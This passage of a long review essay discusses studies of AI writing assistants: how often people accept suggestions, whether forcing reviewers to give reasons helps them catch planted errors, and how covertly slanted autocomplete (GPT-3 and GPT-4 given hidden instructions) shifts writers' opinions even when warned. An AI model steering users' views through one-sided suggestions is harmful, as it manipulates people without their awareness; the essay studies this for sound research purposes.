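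The Indian participants accepted an average of 25% of the suggestions they saw in each task, compared with 19% for the Americans. They also modified at least one accepted suggestion in 63.5% of their tasks, compared with 59.4% for the Americans. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the suggestions suited the Indian participants less well. However, their test of the difference in modification rates treated 100 resamplings of the same essays as separate observations, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Given the spread the researchers report, a gap of four percentage points could easily be due to chance.

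When the researchers tried GPT-4o beforehand, it produced Indian suggestions once the text already contained some Indian context. The slant was therefore strongest when the writer had given the least context. A writer who had begun with Diwali would presumably have got relevant help, while one who paused after "my favourite festival is" would have been shown Christmas.

Leaving out options can also slant a list. If an email app suggested only three ways to accept an invitation, a person who wanted to decline would have to type the reply herself. Smart Reply's rule about including a "no" avoids this, though three short replies still can't cover answers like "yes, but not on Thursday".

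A slant in the tone of suggestions can also carry over into what people write. Arnold and colleagues mention an earlier experiment of theirs in which phrase suggestions affected the sentiment of people's reviews. The experiment had no group that wrote without suggestions, so it couldn't show how much those reviews differed from what people would have written alone.

Writers sometimes notice that AI suggestions are slanted. One participant in *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with AI suggestions, remarked on "how positive these suggestions seem to be" and decided not to use them. Another found a suggestion more negative than they wanted. A slant is easier to recognise when it conflicts with an opinion the writer already holds than when it affects which festival comes to mind. Whether people who accept slanted wording also change their opinions is a separate question.

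### Easier or preferred

A writer may accept a suggestion because she likes the words or because accepting them is less work than thinking of others. A log of acceptances doesn't show which. Some of these experiments help to separate the two reasons.

The restaurant-review study comes closest to holding effort constant. Students needed the same number of taps to insert a phrase with or without the preview, so saved taps can't explain why the preview made them accept more. It may still have saved mental effort by showing them what they could say next. Only nine of the 20 students preferred the keyboard that showed phrases, while eleven preferred the one that showed single words. Those who liked the phrases said the suggestions gave them ideas. Others found the phrases trite and said that single words let them write in their own way.

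When Buschek's study gave people a list of six suggestions, they seem to have accepted them more because they liked the wording than because it saved time. They took an average of 5.5 seconds to find and select a suggestion from the list, compared with 2.4 seconds when there was only one. A reasonably fast typist could enter four words in 5.5 seconds, so many of these people were saving little or no time. They still accepted more suggestions with the list than with a single suggestion, and changed fewer of them.

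The captions are harder to interpret. Arnold and colleagues point out that if people were only avoiding effort, the captions typed without suggestions should have been the shortest, because every letter took a tap. They were the longest, so people weren't simply minimising the total number of taps. But a suggestion changes the relative effort of different words. When "tennis" takes one tap and "green" takes five, someone may leave out "green" even if they would have typed it when every word had to be spelled out.

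People preferred having suggestions. When asked which keyboard had helped most with accuracy, specificity and speed, they gave 206 votes to the one that always made suggestions and 20 to the one that never did. They also rated the work with suggestions about one point easier on a seven-point scale, both mentally and physically. But the captions they wrote with constant suggestions had fewer unpredictable words and probably fewer adjectives. A preference for the tool is therefore poor evidence that people preferred the words it led them to use.

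In *Reactive Writers*, most participants recalled accepting suggestions mainly because they broadly agreed with them. Some accepted text they agreed with only tangentially, and many were more willing to accept a suggestion because they saw it as a template they could change later. On this account, writers accept a suggestion only if they agree with it to some extent, but whether they then look for anything better depends on convenience. Participants may remember their reasons too favorably, but the account fits the other experiments well. It would also explain how people can sincerely endorse sentences they would never have chosen to write.

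### Requiring a written reason

If people accept some suggestions without a firm preference for them, having to explain each choice should change their minds about the bad ones. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec tested this in *Think Before You Accept* (2026) with students in a data science course at an American university. Each student had 20 minutes to write a short data analysis proposal. GPT-4.1 then returned eight suggestions for improving it, four of which the researchers had designed to be bad. One cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, another recommended irrelevant data, a third drew an illogical conclusion from possible results, and the last proposed an unsuitable structure.

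One group of 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion separately. Another group of 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision. The first group accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions and the second 41%. Acceptance of the sound suggestions was 81% without reasons and 86% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The students who wrote reasons were therefore better at telling flawed suggestions from sound ones. The extra effort of accepting a suggestion can't alone explain this, because it should have reduced acceptance of both kinds.

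A third group of students got a screen more like that of a commercial writing assistant, with the option of accepting every suggestion at once, and 32.3% of them used it. In the group that had to decide on each suggestion separately, 30.8% still accepted all eight. Removing the one-click option therefore made little or no difference, although the groups were too small to rule out a moderate one. The students who accepted all eight separately were probably avoiding the effort of judging them, since clicking "accept" took as much effort as clicking "reject". Among students who had to give reasons, 15.6% accepted everything.

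Many of the students' reasons were weak. They accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding", and one justified accepting the fabricated theory with "extra evidence always nice". Most students who rejected the illogical conclusion identified what was wrong with it, but students often rejected the irrelevant data and the unsuitable structure only because they thought the change unnecessary. Some wrote "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion. An employer that kept these comments as proof of review would have a written reason for every decision, including the decisions to accept 41% of the flawed suggestions.

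The extra care raised the median time spent on the eight decisions from about two minutes to about five, leaving aside the students who accepted everything. Each student saw four flawed suggestions, so the fall of 24 percentage points means the average student accepted about one fewer. Three extra minutes therefore avoided roughly one bad change. By Lijo's reasoning, that is worthwhile if a bad change would take more than three minutes to deal with later. But half of these suggestions were bad. If only one in eight had been, and students had caught the same share, avoiding each bad change would have taken about 12 extra minutes. The calculation is rough, partly because the students who didn't accept everything may have differed between the two groups.

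Every student also saw a notice that AI-generated content can include mistakes. Even with that notice, the students who gave no reasons accepted almost two-thirds of the bad advice.

### Pauses and questions

Designers call features like the reason box *cognitive forcing functions*, because they make people think before continuing. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" interrupt hasty decisions. Tao and colleagues cite experiments from 2021 in which Buçinca and colleagues delayed an AI system's suggestions or made people ask for them, and found that people adopted the suggestions more critically. The experiments tested single recommendations, not drafted text. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) write in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* that people in those experiments often found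 the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

Ghosh and colleagues tested questions instead of delays. They recruited 214 people online and showed them a task, such as summarising product reviews, along with GPT-4o's plan and draft. Before judging the draft, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan, with a false option among the answers. Others had to consider how the result would change if a step were different. A third group did both, and a fourth answered no questions. Three of the five drafts contained planted errors.

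People asked to examine assumptions accepted faulty drafts least often, and those asked to consider alternative steps accepted them most often, a statistically significant difference. Neither group differed significantly from people who were asked no questions, which is the comparison most useful to a designer. Answering both sets of questions didn't clearly help either.

A second analysis, which allowed for differences between participants and tasks, makes the result harder to trust. It ranks the assumptions group last for accuracy instead of first, with odds of a correct verdict less than half those of the group without questions. It exactly reverses the order of all four groups, and it also reverses the finding that faulty drafts were harder to judge than sound ones. Counting wrong verdicts as right ones would produce these reversals, though there may be another explanation. If there was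 such a coding mistake, the questions about assumptions worked better than the headline figures suggest, but otherwise they may have done harm.

It is also uncertain how much the questions burden reviewers. Participants' ratings of their workload didn't differ significantly between the groups. But the researchers assigned people to the four groups in turn, and 60 finished in the group without questions compared with 45 in the assumptions group, so at least a quarter of the people assigned to examine assumptions must have left before the end. They may have left for reasons unrelated to the questions, but an office worker can't leave a tedious approval screen so easily and may start clicking through it instead. The people who stayed may also have been more patient than average, which would make the questions look more effective and less tiresome than they were.

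Participants found the questions about alternative steps more helpful than those about assumptions, but the group that answered the questions about alternative steps accepted more faulty drafts than any other. A company that asked its staff to choose between the two designs would probably have ended up with the one that led reviewers to accept more faulty drafts.

### Showing the reviewer where to look

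Other designs are meant to make errors quicker to find, rather than to make people do more checking. They include links from each sentence to its source, marks on doubtful words and tracked changes. Lijo's model and Vasconcelos's maze experiments both suggest that fewer errors should get through when checking is easier.

Source links should be most useful for catching invented references. A student who followed a link from one of GPT-4.1's fictitious references would find nothing, or a paper about something else. The link would be much less useful for noticing that a real data source was irrelevant to her proposal, because she would need to understand both the source and the proposal.

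Reviewers can miss errors even when the evidence is close at hand. The editing screen that Do and colleagues built for audio description links each description directly to its source by playing the video and highlighting the description at the moment it applies. Yet almost none of the editors corrected the wrong angle in the origami lesson. They all had this display, so the experiment can't show whether they would have missed more without it.

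Highlighting doubtful words directs the reviewer's attention to them, but Sarti's experiment with translators did not settle how much this helps. If the highlighting is based on the model's own probabilities, it also reflects how hard each word was to predict. A false statement that many people repeat may be easy to predict and so not be highlighted. A reviewer who checks only the highlighted words would then approve it.

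Tracked changes show only what the software did to an existing text. After Tao's students had chosen their suggestions, GPT-4.1 rewrote their proposals to include them. Tracked changes would have let a student see whether it had altered anything else. They are less useful to a doctor who starts from a complete draft, because she has no earlier version of her own to compare it with. The screen that Do and colleagues designed can also show how much of a description came from the AI and how much from each editor, but this breakdown doesn't show who checked the text.

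Asking the reviewer to write first would give her something of her own to compare with the draft, but it doesn't guarantee independent judgment. Tao's students had all written their proposals before they saw any suggestions, though some had used AI to help, and they still accepted most of the flawed suggestions when they didn't have to explain themselves. Chen's oncologists had answered the same patients earlier, but their edited replies still resembled GPT-4's. Neither experiment included people who hadn't written first, so writing first may still have helped somewhat.

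Writing a full reply before opening the draft would also use up most of the time the draft was supposed to save. It would be quicker for the doctor to read the patient's message and enter one line, such as "needs to be seen today", before the software shows its draft. For the child with signs of ketoacidosis, a doctor who had recognised the emergency would then see her own line above a draft about stomach viruses. The extra step wouldn't help a doctor who had missed the emergency, and every doctor would have to complete it for every message, including requests for a repeat prescription.

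## Whether suggestions change what the writer thinks

In an experiment described in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, AI software suggested text saying that the death penalty should be illegal in America because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. A woman writing a short essay on the subject might type "In my view," and press Tab to accept that suggestion. If somebody asked her the next day whether she agreed with her essay, she might say yes.

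A writer who agrees with an AI-suggested sentence against the death penalty may have held that view for years, or the sentence's constitutional argument may have convinced her on the spot. She may also agree only because the sentence is now in her essay, in which case she might have agreed just as readily with one defending executions. She is sincere in all three cases, and if endorsing a claim requires only understanding it and thinking it true, she endorses it in all three.

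People who ask someone to approve a draft usually want a second opinion on it. If the reviewer formed her opinion by reading and accepting the draft, her approval only repeats what the draft says. Her agreement is good evidence for the draft only if she would have objected to a draft that said the opposite. Nobody can observe that for one person and one essay, but experimenters can give groups suggestions that favor different views and compare what people think afterwards.

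### Two studies of slanted autocomplete

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested whether AI suggestions change writers' views in a study of 1,506 people in the United States. Everyone wrote at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society, on a page made to look like a Reddit discussion. A third wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

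In a survey afterwards, 45% of the people with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. On a numerical scale, the difference was 0.22 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider small. The critical assistant shifted opinions by 0.19 standard deviations in the other direction.

Even a small shift makes agreement less informative. If 45% of people said yes with the assistant and 35% would have said yes without it, then about 10 of every 45 people who said yes did so because of the assistant. Someone reading the survey couldn't tell which ones.

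Writers might not know whether the suggestions changed their views either. Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end of the task to ask people what they had thought beforehand, because stating a view at the start might have committed them to it. The assistant had affected those answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. A reviewer who sincerely claims to have already held a view may therefore be mistaken.

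Several of the same researchers extended this work in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science Advances* in March. It reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a first experiment in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote without help. Another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. A third group had no autocomplete but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to disguise its purpose.

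People with the autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the group that wrote without help, on a scale from 1 (no) through 3 (not sure) to 5 (yes). Science News also reports "almost half a point" but doesn't separate the two experiments. An average shift of half a point could mean half the people moved by one point, or one in eight went all the way from no to yes. The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the autocomplete.

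The second experiment measured each person's opinion weeks before the writing task, so the researchers could see whose opinion had changed. Its 1,097 participants each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions, now from GPT-4, leaned conservative on some topics and liberal on others. People who saw them moved from their earlier opinions towards the position the suggestions favoured, while those who wrote without suggestions didn't. Because the slant varied by topic, a general drift to the left or right can't easily explain the result.

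### People who accepted nothing

About 30% of the people offered autocomplete in the first experiment accepted none of it, and Dolan reports that their attitudes shifted too. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* also says the effect extended to people who used none of the suggested text. Sterling Williams-Ceci, the study's lead author, was less clear. She told Dolan that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions", which could mean that these people's attitudes shifted, or only that the average shifted with them included. If their attitudes hadn't shifted at all, the other 70% would have had to shift by roughly 0.7 points to produce the overall figure. Neither Dolan nor Science News gives a separate figure for the people who accepted nothing.

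If people who accepted no suggestions did move towards the AI's position, their starting opinions probably don't explain it. In the earlier study, people who disagreed with the AI accepted fewer of its suggestions, so those who accept none probably start further from its position than the average person. That should make a shift towards it harder to detect.

A writer can use the idea in a suggestion without accepting its text. *Reactive Writers* examined 1,291 writing sessions with a slanted assistant. People were more likely to write about a topic if they had seen suggestions on it, even after the researchers accounted for text people had accepted directly. The suggestions may not explain all of this link, because the assistant bases them on what the writer has already typed and may be predicting a topic she was about to raise. But in interviews, writers described taking up suggested ideas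 before they had finished thinking of their own, while still feeling in full control of their writing.

### Noticing the slant

About three-quarters of the people who had AI help in the 2026 study called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. Most completely disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking or their arguments. The first result looks somewhat worse than it is because the survey question combines two judgements. A suggestion that the death penalty is unconstitutional is reasonable but not balanced, and someone who noticed this had no obvious way to say so.

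People notice a slant more often when it goes against their own views. In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, 30% of participants whose views conflicted with the assistant's position disagreed that its suggestions were reasonable and balanced, compared with 10% of those who shared its position. So a reviewer who agrees with a draft is the least likely to notice that it leaves out the other side.

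In the second experiment of 2026, the researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others straight afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team was surprised that the advance warning failed, since similar warnings had worked against misinformation.

One reason may be that a warning about bias doesn't show that any particular argument is wrong. A person who knows that the software favours abolition can still find the constitutional argument persuasive. To correct for the bias, she would have to think of the arguments the software left out, which the warning doesn't supply. Williams-Ceci wonders whether people need the warning beside each suggestion as it appears.

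Mor Naaman, a Cornell professor who worked on both studies, told Science News that he uses AI only after writing down his own thoughts. This may not stop his opinions from shifting, since people in the second experiment had also stated theirs beforehand, though weeks earlier. But it gives him a record of what he first thought, which is more reliable than his memory.

### Persuaded by reading or by writing

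The suggestions may simply have contained good arguments. If so, the woman who accepted the sentence about the death penalty changed her mind for a reason, as she might have after reading a newspaper column. Her agreement would still depend on the draft, but a poor argument would not have persuaded her.

If the suggestions changed opinions only through their content, the group that read a list of arguments should have shifted as much as the group that used the autocomplete, but it shifted less. However, people could skim the list once and forget it, while the suggestions kept appearing and continued sentences the writer had just begun. The autocomplete may have had more effect because people paid more attention to it.

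The researchers became more cautious about this comparison. The preprint's abstract attributes the influence partly to people putting biased views into their own writing. The published abstract, reprinted in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, says only that making the biased information easier to bring to mind doesn't fully explain the effect. The experiment supports only the second claim.

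Jakesch and colleagues offer another argument against the idea that the content of the suggestions persuaded writers. Essays leaned towards the assistant's position from the first sentence, whereas convincing arguments should take effect gradually. But a first sentence may lean that way just because it contains an accepted suggestion, so it is weak evidence of when the writer changed her mind.

People can also persuade themselves by putting a case into words. In a 1954 experiment by Janis and King, people who argued for a prediction, such as how many cinemas would still be open in three years, were more likely to adopt it than people who hadn't. This can happen with autocomplete, because people still do much of the composing and have to finish the argument themselves when they accept only half a sentence. In the social media study, they wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested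 text and another 25% jointly with the assistant.

Writers may also change their beliefs because doing so removes the discomfort of having written something they don't believe. A writer who thinks the words came from the software may not feel much discomfort, though.

### Answers people never gave

People may also work out what they think from what they have written. The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in his self-perception theory that people without a settled attitude infer one from their own behaviour, much as an observer would. A writer who is unsure about standardised tests looks at her essay, sees three points in their favour, and concludes that she must support them.

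The autocomplete experiments can't isolate whether writers infer their opinions from what they wrote, because their essays also contain arguments that might persuade them. Experiments on *choice blindness* come closer, because researchers secretly change a person's answer and see whether she notices, without giving her any argument for the new one.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. The questionnaire was on a clipboard with glue on the back. When people turned the first page over, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the glue and came away, uncovering reversed versions underneath. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that they should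 be permitted to. The researchers then asked people to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which were now attached to reversed statements.

People did not notice more than half of the reversals, and 69% of participants missed at least one of their two. Many then defended the reversed answer. Independent raters who read the transcripts agreed that 53% of participants had clearly argued against their original view at least once.

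This shows that people will accept a position as their own because it appears under their name, and then find reasons for it. It doesn't show that their opinions changed, since the researchers explained the trick straight afterwards. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested whether opinions change too. They had 140 people at Lund University in Sweden mark their agreement with political statements on a tablet, and the software moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the scale. Everyone had to read out the altered answers and say how far they agreed. Half also had to explain why.

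A few minutes later, people rated the same statements again. On a 100-millimetre scale, altered answers had moved about 13 millimetres further towards the false position than unaltered ones. That average includes the nearly half of alterations that people had noticed and corrected.

When people let an altered answer stand, their view shifted by about 17 millimetres if they had only confirmed the answer and 26 if they had also given reasons, compared with corrected answers in each group. So people can apparently change their view just by believing they already hold it, and arguing for it may add to the effect. The evidence for the added effect is weaker, because across all altered answers, including corrected ones, giving reasons made a difference of only about 3 millimetres, which could be chance. But a second experiment with 232 people replicated the original findings.

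The people who only confirmed their answers are the closest comparison to a reviewer who signs a finished draft without writing any of it. Their results suggest that confirming a statement may be enough to shift someone's opinion. But they believed that the answer had been theirs from the start, while the reviewer knows that a machine wrote the draft. She can still reason that she must agree with it because she approved it.

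People can also lose track of which machine-written text they preferred. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people read pairs of AI responses and chose the better one, as raters do when their choices are used to train language models. In 200 trials, the researchers swapped the responses and presented the rejected one as the person's choice. Even people who could describe the swapping afterwards had missed most of the swaps made to their own choices. But some of the reasons people gave still fitted the response they had originally chosen. They seem to have kept some memory of it, so not every undetected swap should be treated as a change of mind.

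### Answering to please the researchers

People in experiments sometimes say what they think the researchers want to hear, so the survey results could reflect a wish to please rather than a change in opinion.

Several details are evidence against the idea that participants just gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. When Jakesch and colleagues asked people what the study was about, only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. In the first 2026 experiment, a one-sided list of arguments should have made the researchers' apparent wishes at least as obvious as the autocomplete did, yet it had less effect. Participants who had just been warned that the AI was biased would presumably have tried to resist it if they wanted to please the researchers, but they shifted as much as the others.

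A related explanation is that a person who has just submitted an essay in favour of testing gives a matching survey answer to avoid contradicting herself, even though her opinion hasn't changed. This is harder to exclude, because unrelated questions don't prevent it if she remembers what she wrote. Researchers could test it by having a different organisation ask the question a month later, in a survey with no visible connection to the essay. They could also observe behaviour, such as whether she signs a petition.

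The evidence doesn't identify a single cause, and Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to find one. The comparison with the list makes content alone an unlikely explanation, and choice blindness shows that people's views can change without any outside content. How much content and other causes each contribute when someone accepts a suggestion is unknown.

### Duration, strong views and ordinary assistants

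Both autocomplete studies measured opinions soon after the writing task. Nobody knows whether the shift lasts for weeks or grows with daily use of the same assistant. Strandberg and colleagues repeated their survey after about a week, and the average difference between altered and unaltered answers had fallen from 13 millimetres to about 5. If opinions formed with autocomplete fade at a similar rate, a reviewer who rereads her text a week later would judge it more independently than one who approves it the same afternoon.

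It is also unclear how far suggestions move people with strong convictions. Jakesch and colleagues chose social media because few people have entrenched views about it. The second experiment of 2026 included a harder test, the death penalty, and opinions moved across its topics. But an average can shift because undecided people moved a lot while committed people didn't move. Choice blindness experiments offer some indirect evidence. People in the park noticed more reversals when they had stronger opinions about the statement, but they still missed 31% of the reversals when their original answer was at one end of the scale. In the Swedish tablet experiment, people were most likely to correct answers that were both extreme and confident.

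The most common kind of assistant, one that nobody has told to take a side, is also the least studied. When Jakesch and colleagues told GPT-3 only at the start to favour one side, it followed the writer's opinion whenever she argued strongly for the other, so they inserted a second hidden instruction just before her latest sentence. An ordinary assistant has no such instructions and may mostly give people more arguments for what they have already begun to say. Strandberg and colleagues cite research in which the more arguments people expressed for a cause, the more strongly they came to favour it. If the same happens with ordinary autocomplete, it would push supporters and opponents further apart, and a study that measured only the average opinion would find no effect.

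In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help, and 11,091 others read them without knowing which were which. Readers thought the writers were more opinionated when AI had helped. This hints that AI help changes what writers think, but the study measured how they came across to readers, and their actual opinions may not have changed.

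The writers objected to many of the ways the AI misrepresented them, but they still preferred the AI-assisted text after the researchers told them about the distortions. When Röttger and colleagues used the data to train models that reduced the distortions people objected to, people accepted the resulting text less often.

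## What people say about texts they approved

The writers in Röttger's study preferred the AI-assisted text, but people can prefer a text without regarding it as their own. Logs of clicks and edits don't record whether people think of a text as theirs, so researchers have to ask. They use questionnaires after writing tasks to ask people whose text it is, and surveys to ask workers how carefully they check what AI gives them.

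### Postcards from New York

For *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), Draxler, Werner and colleagues had 30 people each produce four postcards to a friend in July 2022, as if they were visiting New York. They wrote one themselves. For another, GPT-3 supplied the text and they could change up to 30 words. For a third, they chose one of three AI texts, and for the fourth, they had to accept the AI text unchanged. They then uploaded all four to a website that looked like a blog, using a form with an empty box for the author.

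Afterwards, people answered the question "To whom should this text belong" by marking a line from "me" to "AI". They tended to say the AI-generated postcards should belong to the AI. Yet for each kind of AI postcard, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI in the author box. Most of the others signed with their own names. Draxler and colleagues call this mismatch the AI ghostwriter effect.

People who did credit the AI were fairly precise about who had contributed. All seven who credited it on the edited postcard also named a person, while six of the seven who credited it on the postcard they couldn't change named only the AI.

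The mismatch between who people said should own the text and whose name they signed may be smaller than it looks. People were asked who *should* own the text, which is partly a question about fairness, and someone could answer "the AI" without having any particular feeling about the postcard. A name on a postcard also usually shows who sent it, so some people may have signed as senders without meaning to claim that they had chosen the words.

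Their comments suggest other reasons too. Seventeen of the 30 thought that labelling AI-assisted text should not be mandatory. One said it was fine not to label a text if the person using the AI reviewed it before sending, which is roughly what the EU's AI Act allows publishers to do. Another expected people to be offended if they thought the sender couldn't be bothered to write, which is a reason not to disclose AI use whether or not anyone has reviewed the text.

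### How much influence makes a text feel like one's own

Being able to edit a postcard made people feel more in control of it than choosing or simply receiving one, but they didn't claim significantly more ownership of it. The 30-word limit may explain this, since these editors had far less influence over the text than a doctor who rewrites most of a reply. With only 30 people, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference in ownership.

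How much control people felt they had predicted whether they saw a text as theirs better than the method they used did. When Draxler and colleagues compared people who had used the same method, someone who felt 10 points more in control, on a scale of 100, placed the text about 2 points closer to "me". The effect is small, and the cause could be the reverse, because people who think of a text as theirs may remember having had more control over it.

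Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, asked participants to produce stories of 150 to 200 words about three given nouns. Participants wrote one story themselves. For the others, they wrote prompts of set lengths, which GPT-3.5 turned into stories. After each story, they rated personal ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection from 1 to 7. The table gives the average of the four ratings.

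| What the person wrote | First experiment (31 people) | Second experiment (34 people) |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt of at least 3 words | 1.8 | – |
| A prompt of 50–100 words | 3.9 | – |
| A prompt of 150–200 words | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| A prompt of 175–200 words | – | 4.7 |
| A prompt of 200–250 words | – | 4.5 |
| The whole story | 6.3 | 6.2 |

Longer prompts helped only until they were about as long as the story itself. By that point people had nearly written the story, since most prompts contained plot as well as instructions, and some read like unfinished stories. People spent an average of 8.4 minutes on a prompt of 150 to 200 words and 9.5 minutes on a story of their own. The model then reworded what they had written, and their ratings were more than 1.5 points lower than for the stories they wrote alone. People evidently care about choosing the wording as well as the plot.

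A doctor who opens a drafted reply hasn't written a prompt, because the patient wrote the message and the hospital's team wrote the instructions. At least until she starts editing, she most resembles the people in Joshi and Vogel's experiment who typed three words. The participants couldn't edit the finished story, so the experiment doesn't show how much ownership she could recover by editing.

The four ratings were so closely correlated that Joshi and Vogel could treat them as one measure. People who felt that a story wasn't theirs also tended to feel less responsible for it. That is harmless for a story about an apple and a doctor, but a physician who felt the same about a reply to a patient would still be accountable for it.

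It isn't clear whether a weak sense of ownership makes a reviewer more careless. She might let errors pass because the text isn't hers, or cut bad sentences more freely because she isn't attached to them. The two experiments can't settle this because neither planted errors in the text.

In a third experiment, with 156 people, Joshi and Vogel tried to encourage longer prompts without requiring them. Anyone who wrote a short prompt had to hold down the submit button for up to 20 or 60 seconds. Prompts averaged about 75 words with either delay, compared with 35 on an ordinary screen, though many people simply held the button down. The experiment tested prompt length, so it doesn't show that the delay made people feel the stories were more their own.

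The design of a suggestion interface also affects how much people feel they own the text. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) summarises an experiment by Lehmann and colleagues in which people felt more ownership when they inserted suggestions themselves than when the software inserted them. It also reports that in Dhillon's essay experiment, paragraph suggestions, which had raised the essays' scores, reduced ownership more than sentence suggestions did. A company that chose the writing tool that gave employees the strongest sense of ownership could therefore end up with worse text.

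### Different questions about ownership

Researchers use "ownership" to mean several things. The questionnaire in *An empirical study to understand how students use ChatGPT for writing essays* (2024) asks students whether they feel the essay belongs to them, whether they feel they wrote it, whether its success is their success, and whether they want to protect its ideas from other people. A reviewer who spent an hour correcting a draft could reasonably agree that its success was hers but deny that she wrote it. Averaging her answers would give a middling score that doesn't describe her view.

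People also give different reasons for feeling that they own a text. In *Choosing Between an LLM versus Search for Learning* (2024), some students felt that they owned an essay written with ChatGPT because they had verified its information. Others felt they owned it because they had written the prompts, or because the final essay contained what they had understood from ChatGPT's notes. One felt more ownership because ChatGPT's text had no named author to credit. Only the first reason involves checking, so a high ownership score is poor evidence that somebody checked the text.

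### Crediting a person and crediting a machine

People have used ghostwriters for centuries without naming them, so they may leave AI unnamed for the same reasons. Draxler and colleagues tested this in December 2022 with 96 new participants. Each received two finished postcards, one supposedly written by an AI and the other by a human ghostwriter called Sasha. Sasha was fictional, and GPT-3 had generated both texts.

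This time people chose the author from a menu that included "AI", "GPT-3", "Human", "Sasha" and their own name. Seventy-one of the 96 credited the AI for its postcard, and 79 credited the human ghostwriter, Sasha. They claimed slightly more ownership of the AI's postcard than of Sasha's. Several explained that AI is a tool, like a word processor, while one said of human ghostwriters that "we don't want to hurt their feelings".

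Draxler and colleagues report that people credited the AI significantly less often, but their test statistic of 31.9 can't be right for these totals. With a difference of eight people, that test can't produce a value above 8. The difference could be convincing or could easily be chance, depending on how many people credited one ghostwriter but not the other.

The change between the two studies is much larger. For a postcard that people couldn't alter, 23% credited the AI when they had to fill in an empty box, and 74% did when the menu listed it. The second study differed in other ways too, and seeing an AI and a human ghostwriter one after the other may have made people think about credit. Still, many of those who didn't write the AI in the box may never have considered naming it. An employer who wants to know which reports contain AI text would probably learn more from a tick box than from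 a policy telling staff to mention it.

Even with the menu, a quarter of people didn't credit the AI. For either ghostwriter, people's views on who should own the text had little to do with whom they named. If the credit–blame argument is right, those who signed alone claimed more credit than they deserved but were still fully open to blame.

### Remembering one's own essay

Researchers can also test whether writers remember their text, and such a test depends less on the writers' opinions of themselves. Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, had three groups of 18 people write essays with a language model, with a search engine and without tools, respectively. They interviewed everyone after each of three sessions. People who had used the language model reported less ownership of their essays and were worse at quoting from what they had submitted minutes earlier.

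The result is plausible because psychologists have known since the 1970s that people remember words they produced better than words they only read. Kosmyna and colleagues report that by the third session, the language-model group was mostly copying and pasting with little editing. Someone who pastes in a paragraph and says it isn't really hers is accurately describing what happened.

It is less clear whether people who quote a text poorly also reviewed it poorly. A doctor could compare every sentence of a draft with the patient's chart, find it correct, and be unable to repeat any of it an hour later. Remembering the meaning would be better evidence that she had taken it in. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, make a similar objection and point out that the interviewers asked people about their arguments, but the preprint doesn't report the answers.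 They add that the language model's sentences may have been more complex and therefore harder to quote.

Stanković and colleagues also think the study was too small. They calculate that a design like this needs about 159 people for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, a stricter standard than the 80% many researchers use. A small study can still detect a large difference, as this one did for quoting, but small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate its size. The group that used a search engine quoted about as well as the group without tools, so outside help in general doesn't seem to be the problem.

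The fourth session is much weaker evidence. Eighteen people returned, and those who had written alone now used the language model, and vice versa. According to the abstract, the people who had written alone first showed better recall, which would support asking reviewers to write something before they see a draft. But Stanković and colleagues found that the results section and the discussion contradict each other about which group quoted more accurately. Everyone also wrote about a topic they had already covered, so familiarity could have helped both groups.

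No one appears to have independently replicated the quoting result. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (October 2026) still treats it as a limited signal. The paper also describes a randomised study by Barcaui (2025), in which students with unrestricted access to ChatGPT did worse on a test 45 days later than those who had studied by traditional methods. The study supports the broader idea that people retain less when AI does more of the work, but it tested what students remembered from studying, not what people remember of a text they approved.

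### Agreeing with a statement that nobody in the group wrote

People can sincerely endorse words without feeling that they own them. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in political discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested a system that drafts statements of a group's common position (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, *Science*, 2024). They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

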